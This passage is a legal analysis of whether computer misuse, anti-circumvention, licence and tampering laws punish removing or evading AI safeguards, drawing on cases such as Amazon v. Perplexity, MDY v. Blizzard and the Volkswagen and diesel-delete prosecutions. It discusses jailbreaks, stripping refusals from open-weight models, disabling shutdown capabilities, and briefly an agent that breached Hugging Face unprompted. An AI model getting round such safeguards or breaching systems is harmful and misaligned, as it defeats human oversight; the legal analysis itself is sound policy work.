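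So the three users who made acceptable images would have done little wrong if they had paid, and the people who made sexual images of celebrities would have wronged Microsoft mostly by breaking a contract. The celebrities might have their own claims, and prosecutors could bring charges over the images under other laws.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026 a federal appeals court considered the related question of who "accesses" a computer when software does the work. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for users. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that its AI products weren't authorised to use the Amazon store. Perplexity then declined to add an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

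The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, sided with Amazon in March 2026. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company was liable for continuing to use Facebook through its users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon and destroy the data they collected. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

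On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, cancelled the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court held that the assistant is a tool and not a person, so either the user or Perplexity had to be accessing Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user accesses the site and Perplexity helps. It also relied on the rule of lenity, fearing that Amazon's reading could criminalize people for merely using an AI browser.

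The court limited its ruling to the CFAA and its Californian counterpart, and to the facts before it. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," it wrote (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Cooley notes that the result might change if the company had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the website directly. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service and may have other claims. The case hasn't ended, because the court decided only whether Amazon was likely to win. On 18 August Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Yona, 2026), and on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

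Amazon's block on shopping agents isn't a legally required control, but the Ninth Circuit's reasoning also affects people who supply evasion tools. A programmer whose software runs on a customer's laptop and helps the customer get past a hosted model's safeguards could argue that the customer, not the programmer, accesses the model. That argument wouldn't help the Storm-2139 members who ran their own servers between the users and Microsoft, because those servers contacted Microsoft's directly. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning also wouldn't bind a court in Virginia.

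The digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief supporting Perplexity, welcomed the ruling because companies use the CFAA to threaten developers of useful tools. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, is less sure that the ruling settles much. He points out that if Perplexity isn't responsible, its users may be, and that courts will now have to examine how much each provider does for its users to determine who acted. A user who uses an agent on a site that bans agents is probably only breaching a contract, if *Van Buren* applies the way most lawyers think it does.

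The ruling is less helpful if no person told the agent built on OpenAI's models to breach Hugging Face. It is then hard to find anyone who *intentionally* accessed Hugging Face's computers, and the agent itself can't commit the offence. The court's remark about greater autonomy might allow the company to be held responsible for access, but a prosecutor would still need to prove somebody's intent.

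### A model on one's own machine

All these offences require that the person acted without permission. The CFAA requires a lack of authorisation, British law requires that no person entitled to control the computer or data consented, and the Budapest Convention uses the phrase "without right". Someone who downloads an open-weight model and retrains it on their own computer until it stops refusing requests has the necessary permission, because they own the computer and the developer gave them the model.

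A developer might argue that permission ends when the user breaks the model's licence. Sony tried a similar argument in 2011, when it sued George Hotz, partly under the CFAA, after he removed the restrictions on his own PlayStation 3. The parties settled within months without a final ruling, but the argument looks even weaker after *Van Buren*. British law refers to access to a "program or data", which might allow a prosecutor to say that the developer still controls access to a program on the user's computer. A court would probably resist this reading because it would turn ordinary breaches of software licences into crimes.

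Renting a server doesn't change much, because the cloud company has authorised the customer to run software on its machine. A customer who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model there is at worst breaking the company's terms.

The same reasoning protects owners who disable a control that the law requires them to keep. A data centre that turns off the location checks on its own chips hasn't hacked anyone, and neither has an AI company that disables its own shutdown capability. The same is true of the reseller in the hypothetical case, which strips the controls from a copy it already has. But if the reseller had broken into the developer's servers to switch off the shutdown capability there, it could face up to ten years in prison in either the United States or Britain.

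A person who breaks into an AI company's systems and copies a closed model's weights commits a serious offence. Removing the model's safeguards afterwards on their own computer isn't a further computer misuse offence, although it could be the more dangerous act.

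## Can anti-circumvention and licence law fill the gap?

Anti-circumvention law can punish someone for breaking a digital lock on their own computer, which computer misuse law hardly ever does. But the lock has to protect a copyrighted work, and most required AI controls have other purposes, such as preventing dangerous answers or fake videos that pass for real. Licences are more flexible because a company can use them to forbid almost anything, including removing a safeguard. However, they are hard to enforce for open-weight models, partly because it isn't clear that anyone owns copyright in a model's weights.

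### Section 1201 and its European equivalents

Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998, partly to protect the locks on digital films, music and software. Section 1201 (U.S. Copyright Office, *Chapter 121*) forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumventing means decrypting the work, or avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the copyright owner's authority, so the definition covers both tampering and evasion. The U.S. Copyright Office's examples are decrypting a Blu-ray disc to play it on an unauthorised device and bypassing the password on a music streaming service.

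Section 1201 also contains two bans on supplying tools, one for tools that get past access controls and one for tools that get past copy controls. A copy control lets people open a work but stops them from copying it. Getting past a copy control doesn't itself violate section 1201, because copyright law already forbids most of the copying that would follow.

Under section 1201, a tool is illegal if its makers designed it primarily for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the supplier knowingly markets it for circumvention. The copyright owner doesn't have to find a user or show that anyone used the tool successfully. Export control and hacking laws rarely reach a programmer who publishes a removal tool for free and never hears from its users, but section 1201 can.

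Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses and the violator's profits, or choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each device or service supplied. A court can triple the award against someone who violates the law again within three years of a judgment, and reduce it for someone who had no reason to know they were breaking the law. It can also order the tools destroyed.

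A violation is a crime only if the person acts wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offence, and ten years and $1 million for a later one. The programmer who gives the tool away would therefore probably face only a civil suit.

The EU has two main directives on circumvention, which member states implement in their own laws. The 2001 Information Society Directive bans circumvention by people who know, or have reasonable grounds to know, what they are doing. Its tests for illegal tools closely resemble those in US law. Each country sets its own penalties. German law, for example, allows up to one year in prison, or three for commercial offenders, and exempts purely private use.

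The 2009 Software Directive, which applies to locks on computer programs, is narrower. It doesn't ban circumvention itself, and it covers only tools whose sole intended purpose is to remove or get around a program's protection, so a tool with a genuine second use may not be covered. An AI model is partly a program and partly a very large file of numbers, so it is uncertain which directive would apply.

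### Glider, Warden and the garage door

The closest American precedent for an AI safeguard involves Glider, a program Michael Donnelly wrote to play the early levels of Blizzard's online game World of Warcraft automatically. In September 2005 Blizzard launched Warden, which scanned players' computers for such programs before letting them connect and continued checking while they played. Donnelly changed Glider to avoid detection and kept selling it. By September 2008 his company, MDY, had sold 120,000 licences for $3.5 million.

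A trial court entered a $6.5 million judgment against MDY and Donnelly. In December 2010 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected most of Blizzard's claims but upheld one under section 1201 (Callahan, 2010, *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*). The court held that Warden controlled access to the live experience of playing in Blizzard's shared world, which it treated as a copyrighted work. MDY had therefore supplied an illegal tool, even though players who used Glider did not infringe any copyright. Warden didn't control access to the game's code, or to individual pictures and sounds, because players already had those on their hard drives.

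Two parts of this ruling would help an AI company. Warden scanned for forbidden software, and the court accepted the scan as a "process" players had to go through to gain access. An AI company could argue the same about a filter that examines every request. The court also held that a measure needs to provide only some degree of control, so a filter wouldn't lose protection just because users sometimes get past it.

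If all 120,000 licences had counted as illegal tools, the minimum fixed damages of $200 each would have come to $24 million, almost seven times MDY's total revenue. Licences sold before Donnelly added the anti-detection features presumably wouldn't count, but damages on even a fifth of the licences would have exceeded that revenue.

The Federal Circuit, another appeals court, had read section 1201 much more narrowly in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004). Chamberlain made garage door openers whose radio code changed with each use, and Skylink sold a universal remote that worked with them. Chamberlain argued that the changing code controlled access to the copyrighted software in its openers. The court ruled for Skylink because the remote didn't help anyone infringe a copyright. Under Chamberlain's reading, the court warned, a burglar who disabled an alarm could be violating copyright law if the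 house contained books.

The Ninth Circuit thought the burglar example overstated. It also pointed out that section 1201 bans decrypting a work, which doesn't always involve copying it, and held that Congress, not the courts, should fix any bad results. The Ninth Circuit's reading fits the statute's text better. The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement. European law is closer to *Chamberlain*, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nintendo v PC Box* (2014) that the 2001 directive protects only measures against acts that require the copyright owner's permission.

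Under *Chamberlain*, section 1201 would protect almost no AI safety control. Someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison hasn't copied anything that belongs to the AI company. Even under the Ninth Circuit's approach, the company would have to identify a copyrighted work behind the filter. Warden kept blocked players out of Blizzard's game, whereas a filter withholds only one answer. An answer that a model writes by itself generally has no copyright in the United States, where a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that an author must be human.

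Anti-circumvention law is also harder to apply to open-weight models. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a printer maker used an authentication check to keep out other companies' toner cartridges. The court held that the check didn't control access to the printer's software, because any buyer could read the software directly from the printer's memory. It compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house with an open front door. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can likewise read and change every number in the file, and training the model to refuse some requests doesn't block access to those numbers.

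Like computer misuse law, section 1201 does nothing about companies that disable their own controls. It covers only circumvention without the copyright owner's authority, and an AI company usually owns whatever copyright exists in its system.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act could apply if a company locks the software that contains a control. Suppose a chip maker encrypts the firmware that performs a location check, and a data centre breaks the encryption to remove the check. The firmware is a copyrighted program, so under the Ninth Circuit's reading the data centre has probably circumvented an access control. But the chip maker would have to sue its own customer, because federal prosecutors could bring a case only if the data centre had acted wilfully and for gain.

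### A sign is not a lock

In December 2025 Sidney Stein, a federal judge in New York, decided how section 1201 applies to robots.txt. This file asks automated programs not to collect some or all of a website's pages, but they can ignore it. The publisher Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and PCMag, had sued OpenAI for copying its articles. It argued that OpenAI had circumvented an access control by ignoring the robots.txt files on Ziff Davis's sites.

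The judge dismissed that claim. A program can read a page covered by robots.txt without a password or any other process, so the file controls access no better than a "keep off the grass" sign.

Content marks are even less like locks, because they don't stop anyone from opening, copying or editing a picture. Removing a mark therefore doesn't violate section 1201, and a tool that only removes marks doesn't bypass an access control.

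Section 1202 is more promising because it protects information instead of locks. It bans the intentional removal of "copyright management information", which includes a work's title, the names of its author and copyright owner, and its terms of use. Statutory damages range from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, and the criminal penalties are the same as for section 1201. The EU's 2001 directive contains a similar rule.

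Section 1202 would cover few AI content marks, however. The person removing the information must know, or in a civil case have reasonable grounds to know, that the removal will help someone infringe a copyright or hide an infringement. A campaign worker who strips the AI label from a fake video of a politician wants to deceive voters, and may not be infringing anyone's copyright. A label that only identifies the generator probably isn't copyright management information either. The section is more useful when someone strips out metadata containing both the AI label and a photographer's name to republish the photograph.

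### The Copyright Office on red-teaming

Every three years the Copyright Office considers whether to recommend temporary exemptions from the ban on circumvention. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked for an exemption to test AI systems for bias and other faults. The Office recommended against it, mainly because it thought the researchers didn't need one.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) divides AI guardrails into filters outside the model, hidden instructions added to the user's request, and training that makes the model less likely to produce harmful text. The Office found that none of these effectively controls access to a work, because an almost unlimited variety of requests will get an answer. It added that a jailbreak prompt probably doesn't circumvent anything, since the system doesn't appear to process it differently from any other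 prompt. The consequences for the user come instead from how the company applies its terms of service.

The Office also had doubts about fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Research the petitioners cited found that harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, which the Office considered another reason to doubt that the training is an effective control. The Office also found that opening a new account with valid credentials after a ban isn't circumvention.

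Suzy Wilson, a Copyright Office official, told reporters that the decision was not a comment on whether the research was worthwhile and that it "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted the recommendation in full (U.S. Copyright Office, *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding*, 2024).

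The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that the Office must consult, agreed about most of these techniques. But it thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions does circumvent an access control. This exception makes sense because humans usually write those instructions, so the instructions may be copyrighted, unlike the model's ordinary answers.

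The Office's conclusion is probably right, but its main reason is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's ruling, which treated Warden as an access control even though it also let almost everyone through. A better reason is that most guardrails don't control access to a copyrighted work. Courts don't have to follow the Office, and two months after its decision Microsoft based part of its Storm-2139 suit on the theory that getting past content filters violates section 1201.

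The decision gives researchers less protection than an exemption would. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which welcomed the Office's reasoning, points out that breaking encryption to study an AI system for non-security reasons probably still violates section 1201. Even an exemption wouldn't protect people who make or supply circumvention tools for researchers, because the statute allows these temporary exemptions only from the ban on circumvention itself.

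The next round is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office reviewed 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions and intends to recommend renewing every exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will need fresh evidence (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). It has grouped the medical-device petition and the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, but its announcement doesn't identify a class for AI research. Supporters' first comments are due on 7 December 2026 and opponents' on 22 February 2027. Any exemptions will last from October 2027 to October 2030.

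### Conditions and promises in licences

A licence is permission to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid. Some of its terms are conditions, which limit the permission, and others are promises, called covenants. A person who breaks a condition may be infringing copyright, but breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) established that this distinction can help people who give software away. Robert Jacobsen managed a volunteer project that wrote free software for controlling model trains. Matthew Katzer's company copied parts of it into a commercial product without crediting the authors or identifying its changes, both of which the licence required. The trial court thought Jacobsen could sue only for breach of contract, which would have been worth little because the software was free.

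The Federal Circuit disagreed. The licence allowed copying and modification "provided that" users met its terms, and the court held that those words created conditions. It also recognised that authors who charge nothing can still benefit economically, for example by building a reputation or receiving improvements from other programmers. The case went back to the trial court, and in 2010 Katzer settled by agreeing to pay $100,000 and accept an injunction.

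Copyright remedies are much stronger than contract damages, which generally cover only the actual loss. Callahan explains that a copyright owner can recover their losses plus the infringer's profits, or fixed damages of up to $150,000 per work, and may also be awarded legal fees and have infringing copies seized. Copyright also binds people who never agreed to the licence, so the owner can sue someone who obtained the software from a third party.

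Companies can't get these remedies just by calling every rule a condition. The Ninth Circuit held in the Blizzard case that the violation must also involve one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, distributing or adapting the work. It borrowed the example of a licence to make one copy of a book on condition that the buyer doesn't read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies would be infringement, but reading those pages would only be a breach of contract, because copyright doesn't cover reading. Similarly, Blizzard's ban on programs like Glider was a promise because Glider didn't copy or change the game's software.

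For AI models, this rule makes bans on tampering easier to enforce than bans on harmful use. Retraining a model until it stops refusing requests creates a modified version, and the right to adapt a work belongs to its copyright owner. A licence that allowed modification "provided that" the safeguards remained might therefore create an enforceable condition, if the weights are copyrighted. A rule against using the model to write malware is more like the ban on Glider, because the user can break it without changing or distributing the model.

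A toolmaker may be liable for its users' breach of contract. Blizzard also accused MDY of interfering with its contracts by helping players break them. Under Arizona law, Blizzard had to prove that there was a valid contract, that MDY knew about it, that MDY intentionally caused a breach, that its conduct was improper, and that Blizzard suffered damage. The appeals court accepted everything except impropriety, which it left for a trial. Donnelly had evidence that, when he wrote Glider, Blizzard's terms didn't clearly ban such programs. An AI company that wants to use this claim should therefore state plainly in its terms, from the beginning, that users may not remove safeguards.

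### Ending the licence

Termination is often the most effective sanction in a licence, because the company doesn't have to go to court or prove a loss. When Warden first detected Glider in September 2005, Blizzard immediately banned most Glider users. The lawsuit began in 2006, and the appeals court didn't rule until December 2010.

Termination can also strengthen a later lawsuit. Blizzard's terms required players to destroy their copies of the game once their licence ended. A player who kept using the game would have been copying it into the computer's memory without permission, which might have infringed copyright.

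But a company can terminate only the users it identifies. After Donnelly changed Glider, Warden rarely detected it, and he wrote in an email that his strategy was to make detection too expensive for Blizzard to pursue. California's 96-hour revocation rule, which the state softened this September, had the same weakness.

Terminating a licence is much less effective for open-weight models, because the company can't remove the file from anyone's computer and some licences can't be revoked. A company's best remaining option may be to ask hosting sites to take down modified copies. Under American copyright law, sites have a reason to comply, because they can lose their protection from damages if they ignore a valid notice of infringement. That law gives them no such reason to act on a complaint that someone broke a contract.

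### Are model weights copyrighted?

Open-weight licences differ in what they forbid. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets people change the model however they like, so stripping its safeguards doesn't breach the licence. Meta's policy for its Llama 3.2 models, released in September 2024, forbids users from intentionally removing or getting around safety measures. The licence includes this policy, so a user who retrains Llama 3.2 to stop it refusing requests appears to be in breach.

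Meta's remedies would depend largely on whether the weights are copyrighted. The weights are billions of numbers that a training program adjusts to reduce the model's errors, and no person chooses any particular one. American copyright requires human authorship and some creativity. The Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that hard work alone is not enough, so the cost of training a model doesn't help.

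Developers could reply that people chose the training data, the model's design and the examples of good behaviour, much as a photographer chooses the scene that the camera records. They could also argue that weights are part of a computer program, which US law defines broadly as instructions that a computer uses directly or indirectly to bring about a result. The first argument is stronger, but a photographer can usually foresee the picture much more clearly than a developer can foresee the weights. Copyright is more likely to protect the code that comes with a model, but a determined user could replace that code.

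Without copyright in the model weights, there is nothing to license in the strict sense, and *Jacobsen* doesn't help because breaking a licence condition can't infringe a right that doesn't exist. Section 1201 would also protect less than it seems to, because even strong encryption around a secret model's weights would not count as a lock on a copyrighted work unless it also protected copyrighted software or other copyrighted material.

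The EU's separate right for databases that required substantial investment probably doesn't protect model weights either. The Court of Justice held in *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004) that only money spent finding, checking or presenting existing data counts towards that investment, not money spent creating data, and training creates the weights. Trade secret law protects only information that stays secret, so it can't help a company that has published its model.

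A company could still sue for breach of contract, but only against someone who accepted the terms. Clicking "agree" before downloading the model would probably count as acceptance, but someone who got a copy from a friend or another website may not have accepted anything, and without copyright the company would have little legal recourse against them. Even against a user who did accept, the company would struggle to show a financial loss from the misuse of a free model, so an injunction would be more useful to it than damages.

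The legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley reached a similar conclusion in a 2024 paper on AI terms of use. They argued that model weights and outputs are largely uncopyrightable, and that courts may also reject contract claims that try to recreate copyright under another name. They found that model developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or an injunction to enforce such terms. Microsoft filed the Storm-2139 suit the same month the paper appeared, but that suit didn't involve an open-weight licence.

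Since then, no American or European court appears to have decided whether weights are copyrighted, or to have enforced an open-weight licence against someone who removed safeguards. The closest decision came in 2025, when the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled against the company behind the B612 camera app, which had copied the structure and parameters of a Douyin model that turns people on video into cartoon characters. The court relied on unfair competition law, which can protect a company's investment without the court having to decide who the author is. That approach works well against a commercial rival but would be harder to use against a hobbyist who strips a model's safeguards and gives the result away.

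Henderson and Lemley think this weakness is partly a good thing, because private terms can also stifle research and competition. They would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are harmful and ban them directly. A statute could bind people who never accepted a licence, and a regulator could enforce it when the developer had no interest in suing.

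## How have penalties for tampering worked in other industries?

Most penalties for tampering in other industries fall on the companies that make, sell or install the means of tampering, and few on the people who use them. The longest record comes from American vehicle law. One carmaker paid billions of dollars for cheating on emissions, while garages and owners stripped the pollution controls from hundreds of thousands of pickup trucks. California lawmakers considered making it a crime to disable the feature that stops a 3D printer from making guns, then dropped the idea. In the European Union, a haulage company can lose its licence for tampering with the device that records its drivers' hours.

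### The Clean Air Act's bans

A modern diesel truck cleans its exhaust with filters, catalysts and engine software. An onboard diagnostic system monitors those parts and turns on a warning light when one fails. Some owners remove the controls to avoid maintaining them or to get more power or better mileage.

The Clean Air Act, the main US air pollution statute, forbids anyone to remove a vehicle's required pollution controls or stop them working. Before the vehicle is delivered to its first buyer, a person who does this is liable even if they did it unknowingly. After delivery, a person is liable only if they acted knowingly, so a mechanic who breaks a sensor by accident isn't liable.

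The Act separately forbids making, selling or installing a defeat device, which is a part with "a principal effect" of defeating a required control. This ban requires a lower mental state, since it covers people who should have known how buyers would use the part. In *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counts software files that reprogram an engine as defeat devices, so a programmer who wrote such a file and gave it away could be liable for making it. Few of the laws on AI controls would cover a programmer who did the same with a tool for evading those controls.

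The U.S. Code's *Civil penalties* section makes each tampered vehicle and each defeat-device part a separate offence. The dollar amounts below come from the eCFR's *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation, and tables* (2026).

| Conduct | Who | Mental state | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing or disabling a control | Vehicle makers and dealers | None before sale; knowledge after | $59,114 per vehicle |
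| Removing or disabling a control | Anyone else | None before sale; knowledge after | $5,911 per vehicle |
| Making, selling or installing a defeat device | Anyone | Knew or should have known | $5,911 per part |
| Tampering with a required monitoring device | Anyone | Knowledge | Two years in prison for a first conviction, plus a fine |

A dealership that stripped the emissions controls from 100 trucks could owe up to $5.9 million, while an independent garage could owe up to $591,100 for the same work. Actual penalties are usually lower, because a court must consider the size of the business, what it gained, and whether the penalty would put it out of business. The EPA can also impose a penalty without suing, generally up to $472,901 per violator.

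The last row caused most of the trouble, because lawyers disagree about whether a truck's diagnostic system counts as a required monitoring device.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected an emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. In January 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine. It paid another $1.5 billion to settle civil environmental, customs and financial claims, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The department also indicted six executives and employees and required the company to accept an outside monitor.

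Volkswagen's crimes were conspiracy to defraud the government and customers, obstruction of justice, and importing cars using false statements. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Michigan stressed in its copy of the announcement that the company had lied to further the scheme. Prosecutors didn't need a tampering offence, because Volkswagen had to certify its cars to regulators and its certifications were false. An AI developer that lied to a regulator about a required control could face a similar prosecution, even if disabling the control carried only a civil penalty.

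The criminal fine came to about $4,700 per car. The civil penalty for selling 590,000 cars that didn't match their certificates could have reached about $22 billion, at the maximum of $37,500 per car that applied to most of the sales. The civil settlement, which also covered other claims, was less than 7% of that.

An American judge also sentenced two employees to prison in 2017, the engineer James Liang for 40 months and the manager Oliver Schmidt for seven years. Most of the others indicted were in Germany, out of the court's reach. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and engineers and sentenced two of them to prison. The car owners were victims who hadn't known about the software, and many sold their cars back to the company.

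### Half a million pickups

Volkswagen was a single company with records, regulators and a lot to lose, while tampering after the sale involves garages, online shops and truck owners across the country.

The EPA estimated in 2020 that people had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups over about a decade, or roughly 15% of the diesel pickups that originally had them. Over their lifetimes, these trucks will emit more than 570,000 tons of extra nitrogen oxides. That is about as much as adding nine million compliant pickups to the roads, or about 16 for each truck stripped of its controls.

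EPA staff used the sales records of 26 companies. They assumed that each "delete" file sold meant one stripped truck, because sellers usually lock a file to a single vehicle. They counted only heavier pickups whose owners had removed or disabled all the hardware, and only sales that had come up in the agency's investigations. The EPA warned that this was not a national estimate. A speaker on a podcast that the EPA (2023) hosts on its website said the true rate could be as high as 40% of diesel trucks, but that nobody really knows.

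The federal government pursued suppliers of defeat devices, which the EPA made a national enforcement priority from 2020 to 2023. *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the agency concluded 172 civil cases with $55.5 million in penalties, an average of about $323,000. There were also 17 criminal cases, with $5.6 million in penalties and a combined 54 months of incarceration, or about three months per case.

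Targeting companies makes sense because stopping one does far more than fining one driver. If 26 companies account for 550,000 stripped trucks, each accounts for about 21,000 on average. Federal law allows a penalty against an owner who knowingly strips a truck, but the EPA left drivers mostly to the states, many of which ban driving or selling a tampered vehicle.

The penalties didn't prevent large-scale tampering, but it is hard to know how much worse it would have been without the EPA's campaign, because the agency has no national count from before and after. Some sellers also kept their business out of their own records. A higher maximum penalty wouldn't have helped much against a seller the agency couldn't find, and any rule about the size of penalties has the same problem.

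### Why the government dropped the criminal cases

Garages that remove a truck's emissions controls usually also reprogram its diagnostic system, which would otherwise detect the missing parts and turn on the warning light. For decades the government treated both practices as civil matters. Then prosecutors began to use a criminal provision of the Clean Air Act that forbids knowingly tampering with "any monitoring device or method required to be maintained or followed" under the Act.

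The test case was the prosecution of Tracy Coiteux, who co-owned a garage in Washington State. In May 2024 a jury convicted her of conspiracy and eleven counts of tampering. She and her husband had routinely told their employees to remove the controls from diesel trucks and reprogram the diagnostics. *Order* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, upheld the verdict. Judge Benjamin Settle held that the provision covers any monitoring device that any part of the Act requires, and that prosecutors had to prove she knew the facts but not that she knew she was breaking the law. Two other federal trial courts reached similar conclusions about diagnostic systems that year.

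Coiteux appealed to the Ninth Circuit in November 2024. *Appellant's Opening Brief* (Bourelly, George and colleagues, 2025) sets out her case, and Arnold & Porter's *Ninth Circuit to Review Felony Conviction for Vehicle Emissions Tampering* (2025) summarises it. The Act makes carmakers install diagnostic systems and makes some states inspect them. But her lawyers argued that it doesn't order anyone, whether maker, owner or garage, to *maintain* one, so a diagnostic system isn't a device "required to be maintained". They also argued that "monitoring device" means equipment that measures emissions from factories and power stations, and that the Act's criminal enforcement tools don't extend to its vehicle rules. They said that if the text was ambiguous, the court should read it in her favour.

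The Justice Department adopted the defence's view before the court could rule. On 21 January 2026 Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, ordered prosecutors to drop pending cases and stop bringing new ones. According to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*, the order could affect more than a dozen prosecutions and over 20 investigations. The CDLLife report *DOJ will no longer pursue criminal charges for diesel deletes and tunes* quotes the department calling this a use of its "enforcement discretion", with civil penalties still available. President Trump had already pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had served seven months in prison for disabling emissions controls.

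The EPA's own career lawyers disagreed. In an internal memo that CBS News obtained, they argued that the law requires diagnostic software to be maintained in "multiple respects" and that Congress wanted vehicles to meet the standards in everyday use, not only when they left the factory.

The lawyers' account of what Congress wanted is convincing, and the ban on removing controls after sale supports it. But a criminal court has to work from the words of the offence, and the Act doesn't plainly require anyone to keep a diagnostic system working. The claim that such a system isn't a monitoring device seems weaker, because its whole purpose is to monitor the controls. The trial judge found that both courts and Congress had described it that way.

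The Ninth Circuit sent the case back on 26 February 2026 at the government's request, without deciding the question. The trial court dismissed the charges on 2 March, according to *United States v. Coiteux et al*, a case file kept by the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. The dismissal was with prejudice, so prosecutors can't bring the same charges again. Andy Mergen, a former Justice Department appeals lawyer, told CBS News that Blanche's memo was "essentially a confession of error" in a case the government had won, and he doubted that the department had followed its usual rigorous process.

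Rudy's Performance Parts, which had pleaded guilty, also had its probation ended early and its unpaid criminal fines cancelled in March, according to its lawyers at Sidley (2026).

The change doesn't alter the statute, and prosecutors have five years to bring charges, so a later administration could prosecute conduct from this period. Prosecutors also appear willing to proceed when a case involves other crimes. In eastern Washington, they planned to seek a new indictment in a case that also involved smuggling. In the weeks after the announcement, an appeals court in another region upheld a tampering conviction, though that defendant hadn't challenged the Clean Air Act theory.

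### The drafting lesson

The problem in Coiteux's case was that the law required a control at the point of sale, but the offence assumed somebody had a duty to maintain it afterwards. A statute on AI controls could avoid this by stating who must keep the control working, and for how long. The Kill Switch Act does part of this, because it would require covered companies to *maintain* a shutdown capability. The House text of the Chip Security Act doesn't, so a data centre operator that switched off a chip's location check could make an argument much like Coiteux's.

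The government's reading also made the penalties disproportionate. Arnold & Porter points out that silencing the warning light would be a felony, while removing the filters that kept the air clean would be only a civil offence. It would be odd for Congress to have intended that.

One reason to punish interference with a monitor severely is that it hides other violations. A factory that falsifies its emissions readings is in effect lying to the government. The argument is weaker for a truck's diagnostic system, which mostly informs the driver, who usually knows about the tampering already because they paid for it. It is stronger where state inspectors use the system to decide whether a truck passes.

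A legislature regulating AI risks setting a harsh penalty for tampering with logs or making false reports and a mild one for disabling the safeguard the logs were meant to monitor. Prosecutors would then be tempted to stretch the harsher offence to cover disabling the safeguard, as they did with trucks. If lawmakers want removing a control to be punishable by prison, they should create an offence that says so and names the control.

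They could also avoid an argument about fair notice. The government had treated this work by garages as a civil matter for nearly thirty years, and that history helped Coiteux on appeal even though the statute's wording hadn't changed.

### Printers that refuse to make guns

California's AB 2047, which the governor signed on 26 September 2026, is closer to an AI control. It concerns software that examines a design file and determines whether a 3D printer may print it. This software, termed "firearm blocking technology" in the law, resembles a filter that screens requests to a language model.

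When the California State Assembly passed its 3D printer bill in May, the bill included a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each sale of a noncompliant printer, according to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*. Manufacturers would have had to swear that each model complied, and a false statement would have been perjury.

As it stood in June, the bill would also have made it a misdemeanour, a less serious crime, to knowingly disable, uninstall or "otherwise circumvent" the blocker with intent to make firearms. The same clause covered selling a modified printer with intent to help someone make guns illegally.

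The California Senate Committee on Public Safety examined that clause on 30 June in its analysis of *AB 2047* (2026). It asked what "circumvent" was meant to include, and whether any modification of a printer would count. It noted that the ban on selling modified printers applied even if the blocker still worked. But it thought the clause was unlikely to catch hobbyists, because prosecutors would have to prove that the person meant to make guns.

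The versions collected in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) indicate that senators deleted the criminal offence on 2 July, two days after the hearing. The clause authorising lawsuits against sellers and the compulsory sworn statements seem to have been removed on 17 August. The final text makes it unlawful to sell a printer without a compliant blocker, but it sets no penalty and doesn't mention owners who disable the blocker.

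The final text of California's AB 2047 doesn't create a crime, though earlier versions did, and the change is easy to miss. The final bill's title, reproduced in LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026), cites only the Civil Code, but that isn't conclusive because the earlier versions also amended the Civil Code. Two days after the governor signed the bill, the summary in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) still described a new crime, directly above the official text that doesn't contain one.

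Government lawyers could probably still sue a seller under California's unfair competition law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each unlawful business act, a tenth of the penalty in the May version.

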